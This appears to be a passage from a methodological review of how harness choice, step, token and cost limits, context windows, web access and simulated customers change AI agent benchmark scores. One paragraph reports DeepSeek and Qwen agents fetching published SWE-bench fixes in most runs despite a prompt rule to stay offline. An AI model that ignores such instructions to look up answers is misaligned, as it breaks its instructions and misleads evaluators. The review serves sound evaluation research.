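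Even if switching harnesses changes as many outcomes as a rerun does, the harnesses may not be equally good. Gains and losses after a rerun should roughly cancel, while a switch to a worse harness could produce the same number of changes, mostly losses. The larger task set is therefore the better test. Four models ran on it, giving 12 comparisons between two harnesses on the same model. In eight of those, the 90% interval excludes a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, and the interval excludes a difference of more than 2 points.

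A single run can mislead, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's results on the larger set show. In the first run, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gap that an evaluator could have published as a harness effect. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

The pattern also held outside bug fixing, at least for this one model. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the intervals exclude any gap above 2 points. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code scored highest in one run and lowest in the next.

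### Pairings that broke the pattern

Liu and Han did find some large effects, all specific to one model. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. The likely cause is the output cap, the limit on the length of a single response. When a response hits the cap, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 of Qwen's runs ended with a truncated response, and 33 of those failed. With a higher cap, successful attempts on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits the explanation but is not statistically significant.

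In an independent comparison, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, with the output cap set to each model's maximum. OpenCode was the best of the seven harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B, with 65.1 points. The tasks were different, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the cap, but it does show that OpenCode isn't a bad harness for Qwen in general.

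With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode had the opposite effect, beating mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks (90% interval 7 to 23). On the other 445 tasks, the gap between the two harnesses was less than 2 points. Whether an evaluator would recommend OpenCode for this model therefore depends on which tasks they tested.

A setting's effect can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses.

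### Other swaps with the model held fixed

Several other experiments fall between the two positions. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the harness moved the pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and changing the model moved it by 4 to 10. Only the 8-point gap, between Goose and the other two harnesses on MiniMax M2.5, is close to distinguishable from noise. In four of the six model-harness combinations, the paper reports one or two fewer solved tasks than its pass rates imply, so small differences in its results deserve little weight. The harnesses differed far more in token use than in pass rate.

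Liu and Han report that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) found a span of 4.9 points across five harnesses using the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models using the same harness. The second span is 3.4 times the first. Having twelve scores instead of five explains only part of that difference, since it would widen the span by a factor of about 1.4 on average if the scores follow a normal distribution. Most of the harness comparisons were single runs, so it is unknown how much of the 4.9-point span came from run-to-run variation.

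Updating a harness can have little effect on its scores. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, a command-line coding harness, with the same model on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The share of bugs fixed did not improve significantly, and some early releases did better than later ones. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out modest gains, but the result is evidence against assuming that a newer release must be better.

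The widest gaps come from experiments with more varied harnesses. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose harnesses on 350 bug-fixing tasks in eight programming languages, running each pairing of harness and model three times. With Qwen 3.6-flash, Hermes Agent scored 62.8% and GenericAgent 38.5%, a gap of 24.3 points. The same two harnesses were 10.2 points apart with each of the other models, GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

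Much of this spread comes from one design, shared by two of the seven harnesses, GenericAgent and Meta-Harness. Meta-Harness is an automatically modified version of GenericAgent that was developed on the test tasks, so it isn't a fair competitor. Without those two, the gap between the best and worst harness shrinks to 10.3 points for Qwen and to 4.4 and 5.6 for the other models. Hermes Agent was best for all three models, though it beat the runner-up by only 1.9 points each time. Liu and Han, in contrast, found no consistent leader.

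In *Harness-Bench*, the best and worst harness were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the ten models. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. Goose has no tool for reading text files, so models have to use the shell. Qwen repeatedly called a `read` tool that didn't exist, while other models in the same situation switched to the shell. These calls can't explain the whole gap, because they occurred on only 33 of the 261 tasks that Yao, Tan and colleagues inspected. In some other runs, Qwen worked out the key decisions in its reasoning but never wrote the required files.

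The team also tested whether matching harnesses to models improves results. They chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and tested that choice on the rest. Compared with using one harness for all models, this changed the mean score by no more than 0.14 points, although it raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points. Apart from obvious mismatches like Qwen in Goose, most of the differences in mean score that looked specific to a pairing therefore didn't help predict results on new tasks.

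### Runs that finish and runs that succeed

A low score doesn't show whether the model failed at the task or the run broke down. *When Agents Fail* separates the two with the valid completion rate:

```
valid completion rate =
    runs that end normally and leave a result the scorer can read
    / all runs
```

A run that stops cleanly with a wrong answer counts as a valid completion, but one that times out after fixing the bug doesn't.

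The paper crosses four models with four harnesses and runs each task four times. One of its benchmarks, ClawMark, consists of simulated office work that lasts several days. Kimi K2.7 had these results on it:

| Harness | Valid completion (%) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 88.00 | 70.36 |
| DeepAgents | 53.25 | 58.65 |
| Codex CLI | 100.00 | 11.96 |
| Pi CLI | 99.25 | 11.93 |

The two harnesses in which almost every run ended properly had by far the lowest scores. Nearly half of the DeepAgents runs ended abnormally, but because ClawMark gives partial credit, those runs still contributed almost a third of the DeepAgents score. Discarding them as technical failures would understate what the system had done.

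The researchers checked the logs for a reason and found that in 40.5% of the Pi runs and 6.75% of the Codex runs, Kimi's reasoning included a planned action but the response contained neither a tool call nor any text. The other two harnesses had no such cases. This is only a partial explanation, because within Pi and Codex the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected runs. A serving fault could also produce empty responses, since the team hosted Kimi on its own server and each harness connected to it through its own interface.

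A model can finish tasks reliably in every harness and still get very different scores. In each of four harnesses, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview averaged between 91.3% and 94.0% valid completions across four benchmarks. Yet its score on LOCA-Bench, which requires planning over a very long context, ranged from 20.7 in DeepAgents to 50.7 in Codex CLI. MiniMax M3's score on that benchmark ranged from 12.7 in Pi CLI to 87.0 in Codex CLI, and both differences are far larger than reruns produce.

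### The same ratio for every grid

The ratio that Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose can be calculated for any experiment that tests each model with each harness. The table applies their formula to the published scores. For *Harness-Bench*, it includes the eight models accessed through APIs, whose average scores are close together (65.8 to 70.7). For *Claw-SWE-Bench*, it leaves out Meta-Harness, and for Liu and Han, it covers the three models that ran on all the easier tasks.

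| Experiment | Models × harnesses | Average HV | Average MV | HV / MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 18.5 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| *When Agents Fail*, 45 hard coding tasks | 4 × 4 | 122.2 | 123.2 | 1.0 |
| *Harness-Bench* | 8 × 7 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 7.6 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| *When Agents Fail*, Terminal-Bench 2 | 4 × 4 | 21.2 | 43.7 | 0.5 |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | 3 × 6 | 28.6 | 93.2 | 0.3 |
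| Liu and Han, 445 tasks | 3 × 3 | 6.9 | 35.7 | 0.2 |

Only one grid supports the strong version of the thesis, that the harness dominates. The harness does not clearly outweigh the model in any of the other experiments. The cautious version, that harness variance is often comparable to model variance, holds up in *Harness-Bench*, where the eight models are similar. However, each pairing ran only once, so part of both variances is noise.

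The ratio is also a poor guide to the size of either effect. *Harness-Bench* and the 45 coding tasks both give a ratio of 1.0, but the variances are almost thirty times larger in the coding tasks, mainly because MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7 did very badly in two of the four harnesses. An evaluator needs the variances themselves, above all the interaction variance, to judge whether a ranking is reliable.

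### Does the ranking survive a change of harness?

The choice of harness can change scores a lot without changing how the models rank, if the gaps between the models are wide enough. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat GLM 5.1 and GLM 5.1 beat Qwen 3.6-flash in all seven harnesses, even though the choice of harness moved Qwen's score by up to 24 points.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) also found that models ranked in the same order in every harness. It tested Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on 36 AI research tasks, with three runs of each, in Claude Code, OpenCode and each developer's own harness. No model's best-of-three score differed by more than 0.035 between harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Opus had only two different harnesses because Claude Code is its developer's own.

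*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) looked at many agents together and concluded that changing the harness changes scores but roughly preserves rankings. It suggests that this is because few harnesses can lift a weak model above a much stronger one on a hard benchmark, and because harnesses tuned to one family of models may be a minority, so that their effect is diluted in an average over many agents. Neither reason gives much assurance that two similar models compared in one particular harness would keep their order in another, and most leaderboards have such comparisons near the top.

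Changing the harness can change the order of the models. On the 45 hard coding tasks in *When Agents Fail*, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 5.6 points in Codex CLI but lost to it by 30.6 points in OpenCode. Among the eight API models in *Harness-Bench*, Kimi-K3 came last in Claude Code and third in OpenCode, but GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven harnesses and second in the other.

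Other reversals are less certain. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured how well four models followed banking conduct rules in five harnesses. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to look up the policy through a search tool (82.1%). The confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap, and the paper treats the changes in rank as a warning about relying on one harness. In a small test on τ-bench, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points and changed its rank relative to two Claude models. Scores in that test varied by about 13 points between single runs, and one task was worth almost 7 points.

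*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing the harness can substantially alter which models appear best on some benchmarks, but affects rankings less on others. It also estimates an 84% probability that the harness has more influence than the model on which tasks get solved, once overall differences in ability are set aside. Liu and Han found that swapping the model changed twice as many outcomes as swapping the harness, which seems to conflict with this estimate. But their count includes differences in ability, and their strongest model solved more than three times as many hard tasks as their weakest. An 84% probability also leaves considerable room for doubt.

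### Why the studies disagree

Part of what looks like a harness effect can be poor integration with the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues ran OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, with GLM 5.1 through two adapters (code that connects a harness to a benchmark). With the bare adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format that lists edited lines. In 69.1% of cases the patch couldn't be applied, often because of wrong line numbers or a missing line break, and the score was 19.3%. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's code extracted the changes. The score rose to 71.2%. This 52-point difference comes from how the evaluator collected the answer, and it is more than twice the largest gap between any two harnesses in the study.

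The choice of harnesses also matters. Liu and Han compared three mature products and made them more alike by giving them the same step limit and installing a search program that OpenCode can't download without network access. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared a deliberately bare harness with a deliberately elaborate one. Simple harnesses don't necessarily do worse, since mini-SWE-agent is about as simple as a harness can be and scored about as well as the others.

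The step limit may explain this difference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues stopped every run after 50 steps, and running out of steps was a common failure in their Minimal harness. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, so a limit of 50 would have cut off many of those runs. A harness that helps the model work in fewer steps has a large advantage under a tight limit, but perhaps none under a generous one. Nobody has run the same harnesses under both limits.

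Training a model on one harness can create a very large gap between its scores in that harness and in others. Thangarajah and co-authors (2026), cited by Liu and Han, found that models fine-tuned on records of one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models' scores varied far less between harnesses. Nemotron-Terminal's lead in Terminus 2 might shrink in another harness for the same reason.

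General-purpose models seem less dependent on their developers' own harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks, and its lead of about 2 points in Claude Code on the easier tasks was not significant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness and 19 to 23 in the others. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Kimi-K2.7-Code averaged 0.055 higher in Kimi's harness than in Claude Code, but it also averaged 0.046 higher in OpenCode, which belongs to neither developer.

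## Limits and environment: steps, tokens, money, context, network access and simulated users

The step limit may explain part of the disagreement over harness effects, but evaluators can also cap tokens, time or money, or fix the reasoning effort. Two models that take the same number of steps rarely use the same number of tokens, take the same time or cost the same. Papers often say that every model had "the same budget", but the evaluator has to choose which quantity to equalise, and each choice favours some models over others.

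### Five kinds of equal budget

| What is equal | Tends to favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Large models that finish in few steps | A small model that needs many steps runs out first |
| Tokens | Models that reason and explore briefly | Price and speed don't count |
| Wall-clock time | Models on fast servers, often small ones | A slow large model gets fewer steps |
| Money | Cheap models | They can take more steps for the same sum |
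| Reasoning-effort setting | Models whose setting allows the most reasoning | "High" is a different amount for each developer |

Harnesses define a step differently. Liu and Han set a 300-step cap that covered only the main conversation and did not count calls by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts). Vats and Golev limited two harnesses to 40 turns. Their third, OpenCode, had no setting for a turn limit, and 12% of its runs with one model and 29% with the other reached 40 turns or more. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, Kimi K3 in one harness matched the best scores in about half the steps that a ReAct-style harness needed. The paper warns that each harness counts steps and tokens in its own units, so such comparisons are only indicative.

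The effect of a time limit depends on the server as well as the model. On the two Qwen models, Liu and Han generally gave Claude Code twice as long as the other harnesses, because each of its steps took about twice as long on their server. A time limit can end many runs without greatly reducing the number of successes. In one setup, OpenCode had 5,760 seconds per task, and 12 of its 90 runs timed out. With a limit of 36,000 seconds, no runs timed out, but successes rose only from 31 to 32 of the 89 scored runs.

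Effort settings are the least standardized of the five limits. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a study of reasoning costs, had to use a different list of official settings for each model. Kapoor and colleagues defined "high" as 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how many tokens its levels allow.

### An example in which the order changes

Suppose a small and a large model attempt the same 100 tasks. All the numbers here are invented. A step costs $0.01 with the small model and $0.04 with the large one. The table shows how many tasks each model has solved after a given number of steps.

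| Steps | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 48 |
| 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 56 | 66 |
| 200 | 62 | 68 |

With 50 steps each, the large model wins 60 to 40. With $1 per task, the small model can take 100 steps and the large one only 25, so the small model wins 56 to 48. If a step takes 3 seconds with the small model and 12 with the large one, a five-minute limit allows the same numbers of steps as the $1 budget and gives the same result.

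Which model is better for the same money also depends on the budget, so a comparison has to specify it. At $2 per task the small model still leads, by 62 to 60. At $4 the large model can take 100 steps and solves 66. If the small model solves nothing more after 200 steps, it stays at 62 and again falls behind.

### When another attempt helps

The small model could also spend its savings on starting over. For the price of one 50-step run of the large model, it can make four runs of its own. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.4, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the four is right is

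1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87.

That is far higher than the large model's 60%, but a benchmark normally scores one submission, so the agent has to identify the successful attempt. If it picks one at random, its chance of success is still 40%.

Now suppose the agent has a test that accepts every correct solution but also accepts a wrong one with probability *q*. It retries until the test accepts something, then submits that. Its success rate is then

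p / (p + (1 − p)q).

With *q* = 0.5 this gives 57%, and stopping after four attempts lowers it by less than a percentage point. The small model still scores lower than a single run of the large one. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model tends to fail the same tasks again.

How well an agent can check its work depends on the task. In many security exercises the agent has to find a secret string, and finding it confirms that the agent has succeeded. A coding agent can run the repository's visible tests, but it is scored on hidden ones. A customer service agent that has cancelled the wrong flight may not get a second attempt.

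### What a harness costs

Vats and Golev report the largest gap in token use. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used 28,142 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1,147,740, about 40 times as many, although their pass rates were 2 points apart. Tokens per solved task is the total for all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of solved tasks. The gap was about the same with MiniMax M2.5.

The Goose figure is hard to believe, though. It comes to about 13,000 tokens per run, or a little over 700 per turn, but a harness normally resends its instructions, tool descriptions and the history at every turn. In Liu and Han's runs, the shortest set of instructions and tool descriptions alone took about 800 tokens, and on the one model they analysed in detail, input averaged at least 35,000 tokens per step in every harness. Goose reports a single total with no split between input and output. That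 total probably leaves out most of the resent text, so the true ratio may be far below 40. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because it uses totals, but they also name token accounting as a possible cause of the gap.

Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's tokens and the vendor's list prices. The table shows the ratio of the cost per run in the most expensive of their three harnesses to that in the cheapest. Where an entry has two figures, they come from two runs.

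| Model | Tasks | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45 hardest | 3.2, 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 45 hardest | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 hardest | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 hardest | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 hardest | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 445 others | 1.03 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost about three times as much per solved task as OpenCode (4.28 yuan versus 1.36) but solved only slightly more attempts (41 of 90 versus 36).

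A short formula explains why the cheapest harness changes with the model. Let *a* be the number of tokens in the fixed instructions and tool descriptions, and let each step add *h* tokens to the history. Over *n* steps, the model reads about

n·a + h·n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. The fixed part grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the history part grows with its square. Claude Code's fixed part is about 16,600 tokens and mini-SWE-agent's about 800. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on average and Claude Code 104. Using the measured growth per step (1,037 and 1,308 tokens), the formula gives roughly 10.3 million input tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 8.7 million for Claude Code. The harness with the shortest instructions consumes the most.

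Nearly all of that input is text the server has just processed, and vendors charge less for it. GLM's vendor charges 29% of the normal input price and DeepSeek's charges 3%, so a long history is much more expensive with GLM than with DeepSeek.

An equal token budget can turn differences in output length into differences in score. Liu and Han took finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and counted a task as failed if the model had written more than about 7,900 tokens. The three harnesses had practically tied without this limit, but with it Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. Harnesses with less output per run scored higher. Liu and Han didn't rerun anything under the limit, and a model that knew about it might have written less.

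### Plotting score against cost

Plotting each agent's score against its cost lets readers apply their own budget, so the evaluator doesn't have to pick one. The useful agents lie on the Pareto frontier, where no other agent beats them on both score and cost. Kapoor and colleagues join neighbouring points on the frontier with straight lines, because a user can reach any point between two agents by splitting tasks between them, for example by sending 30% to one and 70% to the other.

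On average, fewer than a third of the models tested were on a benchmark's cost-accuracy frontier. The cheapest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was on the frontier for seven of the nine benchmarks, while the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.1, was on it for one of the eight it ran on. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

The frontier depends on whether models are compared by tokens or dollars. When the team counted tokens, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three benchmarks. *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction finance, shows how much the price of the same number of tokens can vary. Running its 40 tasks five times each took about 10 million tokens with DeepSeek-V3.1. That many tokens costs $0.78 to $2.98 at open-model prices, but would cost $12 to $57 at Claude's list prices, depending on the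 tier and before any discount for repeated text.

Dollar figures also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. If a report gives separate token counts for new input, repeated input and output, readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

Cost can also distinguish models whose scores no longer differ. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) returned to CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers. GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less.

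Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, used the leaderboard's data to draw a separate frontier for each harness. In some cases, switching from a general-purpose harness to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. In their regression, which controls for price and benchmark, the harness explained more of the variation in scores than the model did.

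These results are weaker than they seem. Each frontier covers all the models that ran in that harness, so the two points being compared may belong to different models. On CORE-Bench, for example, Claude Code ran with Claude models. The comparison also has only one general-purpose harness as its baseline, and the authors warn that the specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks. The hundredfold figure is best treated as an upper extreme for whole agents. Liu and Han held the model fixed, compared mature products, and found no gap larger than fourfold.

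### More reasoning and larger token budgets

More reasoning doesn't reliably raise scores. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and in 21 of them the higher setting scored the same or worse. That count is close to what chance would produce if effort made no difference, so it isn't good evidence that more reasoning lowers scores. The models tested also date from 2025.

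With newer models, the benefit of extra effort depends on the tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) timed agents that operate a computer through its screen. On OSWorld, an established benchmark of desktop tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both low and medium effort, but medium effort took 250 seconds per task instead of 127 and cost about twice as much. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort came within 2 points of its score at the much higher "xhigh" setting. On the harder OSWorld2, going from medium to high effort raised Astra's score by 7.8 points and took 10% more time, a benefit that an evaluator who tested only on OSWorld would miss.

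Raising the limit on total tokens has a clearer effect. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* identifies those tasks as Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-bench Pro and reports a gain of about 22% on mathematics and academic questions.

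These findings are compatible with the flat results for reasoning effort, because an effort setting changes how the model behaves at every step and can lead it to take a worse approach, while a token limit only determines when the harness ends the run. AISI also plots cumulative successes, so a task solved after 2 million tokens still counts at 10 million, and the curve can never fall. The curves do show that the agents were still solving tasks at the point where a tight limit would have stopped them.

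A low token limit can distort comparisons between models, because it most understates the abilities of those that make slow but steady progress. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens when estimating the length of the cyber tasks it can complete. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so a higher limit could raise their scores only slightly. A weaker model that needed 10 million tokens for the same task would get no credit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to measure recent models.

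### Short context windows

A run can fill the model's context window long before it uses up its token budget. Evaluators who host models themselves often set a short window because each token in the window takes up server memory.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested two configurations of one harness. The control kept the full history and ended the run when the history no longer fitted in the context window. Once the prompt filled half the window, the alternative cut older tool results to their beginning and end, but always kept the four newest in full. The table shows how many of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved.

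| Context window (tokens) | Full history | Shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The choice made no measurable difference in the widest window. The control lost 59 tasks in the narrowest window compared with the widest, and shortening recovered about half of them.

The shorter history may not account for the whole improvement. The alternative configuration also told the model to change its approach when it repeated a failing command, and it repaired or blocked some faulty commands. Lewis tested these changes only together, so can't say how much each contributed. Both configurations had 480 seconds per attempt, but in the narrow window the alternative used about twice as many turns and total tokens, mainly because the control stopped when its window was full. Each task ran once per configuration.

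The same package helped three other models in the narrow window, but not equally:

| Model | Full history | Shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43 | 72 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32 | 54 |
| Devstral | 22 | 53 |
| Nemotron | 16 | 25 |

The models stayed in the same order, but Qwen3.8's lead over Devstral shrank from ten tasks to one. A ranking from the control would partly have reflected how quickly each model fills its context window.

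Even a large context window can overflow. In one run by Liu and Han, Qwen3.8-27B had a 131,000-token window, and 11 of its 45 attempts in mini-SWE-agent ended because the history no longer fit. The harnesses that compress their history solved only three of those 11 tasks, so most were probably too hard for the model anyway.

### When the answer is on the web

A web search can usually find the published fix for a SWE-bench task. Liu and Han gave agents web access in early runs. They later searched the logs of 439 runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models and found that the agent had fetched the published fix in 312 (71%). In almost all of these, the agent then edited a file. Claude models did the same in only 4 of 445 runs.

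Among the DeepSeek and Qwen runs, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The tasks in the two groups may differ in difficulty, so the 25-point gap isn't a reliable estimate of the benefit of fetching the fix. In a ranking, an open network would still have helped DeepSeek and Qwen far more than Claude. Liu and Han discarded these scores and enforced the offline rule through the network instead of the prompt, so a model couldn't ignore it.

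Because web access was cut off, the team had to drop eight tasks whose tests call a public web service. OpenCode also couldn't download the search program it normally uses. Without it, OpenCode scored 11 points lower with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hardest tasks, though a gap of that size on so few tasks could be chance.

Benchmarks that test web research can't be run offline. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent found the official answers on a dataset site or in a paper. Epoch AI points out that evaluators have to keep updating their lists of blocked sites because new copies of the answers keep appearing. The harness can also leak answers. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for the runs that one published harness for τ-bench included real test tasks among its worked examples.

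### Simulated users

In τ-bench and its successors, replacing the model that plays the customer can change the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tried seven models as the customer on 375 tasks. The average score ranged from 64.4% with GPT-5.4-mini to 79.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On retail tasks alone, it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. Each task ran once per customer model, so some of the spread is noise, but a 30-point gap on 114 retail tasks is much too large to be noise alone.

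Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a smaller effect with GPT-4o as the agent. Over three runs of the 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulating the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

Either gap could easily exceed the difference between two neighbouring models on a leaderboard, so every agent should face the same simulated customer. This means a model shouldn't play the customer in its own test. Epoch AI used GLM-4.6 this way in its provider test, but it was scoring only one model. It is unknown whether changing a shared customer would also change the agents' ranking, because both studies tested a single agent.

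Some faults in the simulated customer affect the score much more than others. The most common fault Jain and Sandhu found was that the customer volunteered information before the agent asked for it, against the benchmark's instructions. This changed the pass rate by only about 4 points on average, but in successful runs it saved the agent about one tool call, which makes the task easier and matters under a step limit. Customers that abandoned or changed their goal were rarer but lowered the pass rate by about 52 points.

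Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 models in the same role. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often than they did with people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic customers.

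Seshadri and colleagues measured the gap on 18 retail tasks, which they chose so that GPT-4o's average success with a simulated customer was 50%. With human participants in the United States, it was 45.2%. The simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks, where it failed all five simulated runs but succeeded with 30.8% of the human customers. Part of this difference is a selection effect, since tasks chosen for five failures in a row will tend to look easier in any new test. The agent also succeeded for 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that a test with a single simulated customer can't measure.

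## Whether a shared setup is fair to small and large models

Giving every model the same harness, limits and simulated customer can still favour one of them. This concern is greatest for small models. Wang and Huang point out that the developers of OpenCode and Goose designed those harnesses around strong models, which write tool calls reliably and correct their own mistakes.

### When a common harness is neutral

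Let B\*(M) be model M's score in the harness that suits it best. Moving M from there to a shared harness H costs it

L(M) = B\*(M) − B(M, H)

points. The difference between two models in the shared harness is then

B(M₁, H) − B(M₂, H) = [B\*(M₁) − B\*(M₂)] − [L(M₁) − L(M₂)].

The first bracket compares the models at their best. The shared harness produces the same result only if the second bracket is zero, which means that moving to it lowers both models' scores by the same amount. A harness that lowers every model's score by 20 points is neutral, but one that lowers the first model's score by 2 points and the second's by 10 is not.

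In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three lightweight coding models in six harnesses on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first four harnesses in the table let the model choose each action. AutoCodeRover takes the model through a search phase and then a repair phase, and Agentless follows a fixed sequence in which the model never runs a command. The table shows the number of tasks solved.

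| Harness | Devstral-Small | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 54 | 42 | 63 |
| OpenCode | 44 | 51 | 61 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 49 | 57 |
| SWE-agent | 31 | 51 | 22 |
| AutoCodeRover | 27 | 28 | 19 |
| Agentless | 17 | 23 | 39 |

GLM solves 29 more tasks than Qwen when both run in SWE-agent, but Qwen solves 12 more when each model runs in its best harness. The ranking changes because Qwen solves 41 fewer tasks in SWE-agent than in its best harness, while GLM loses none. OpenHands is closer to neutral, since GLM solves 9 fewer tasks there than in its best harness and the other two models match their best results.

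The variance of these 18 scores splits into 22 from the models, 127 from the harnesses and 78 from the interaction between them. Only the interaction makes a shared harness favor some models over others. Random error from testing on 100 tasks can account for at most about 14 of the 78.

Faults in the setup may explain some of the unequal losses in score. Qwen3-Coder-Next's developer reports 70.6% to 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses, so a score of 22 suggests a problem with the integration or the run limits more than with the model. Zhao and colleagues adjusted some limits during the evaluation, and the limits aren't equivalent between harnesses. They also ran Agentless and AutoCodeRover without some of their testing stages. Devstral's developer built the model with the team behind OpenHands, the harness in which it scores highest. A parser fault that affects only one model makes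 the comparison as unfair as a harness design that doesn't suit that model.

Size doesn't explain which models do worse under a shared harness. The gap between best and worst scores is 44 tasks for Qwen, which has 80 billion parameters in total, 28 for GLM (30 billion) and 37 for Devstral (24 billion). Devstral has the most active parameters because it is dense, while the other two use about 3 billion per token. The harness can also make little difference to a model with few active parameters. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, it solved 19 of 50 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 20 in both OpenCode and Claude Code.

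### Three hypotheses about who gains

Call a harness simple if it offers the model little beyond a shell, and rich if it adds things like file tools, planning, summaries or checks. A model's gain from the rich harness is

G(M) = B(M, rich) − B(M, simple).

The gain could depend on a model's ability in at least three ways:

- **Compensation.** The rich harness supplies what a weak model lacks, so the gain falls as models improve. If every model runs in the simple harness, the weak ones look worse than they need to.
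- **Amplification.** Strong models make better use of the extra tools, so the gain rises with ability, and a shared rich harness widens their lead.
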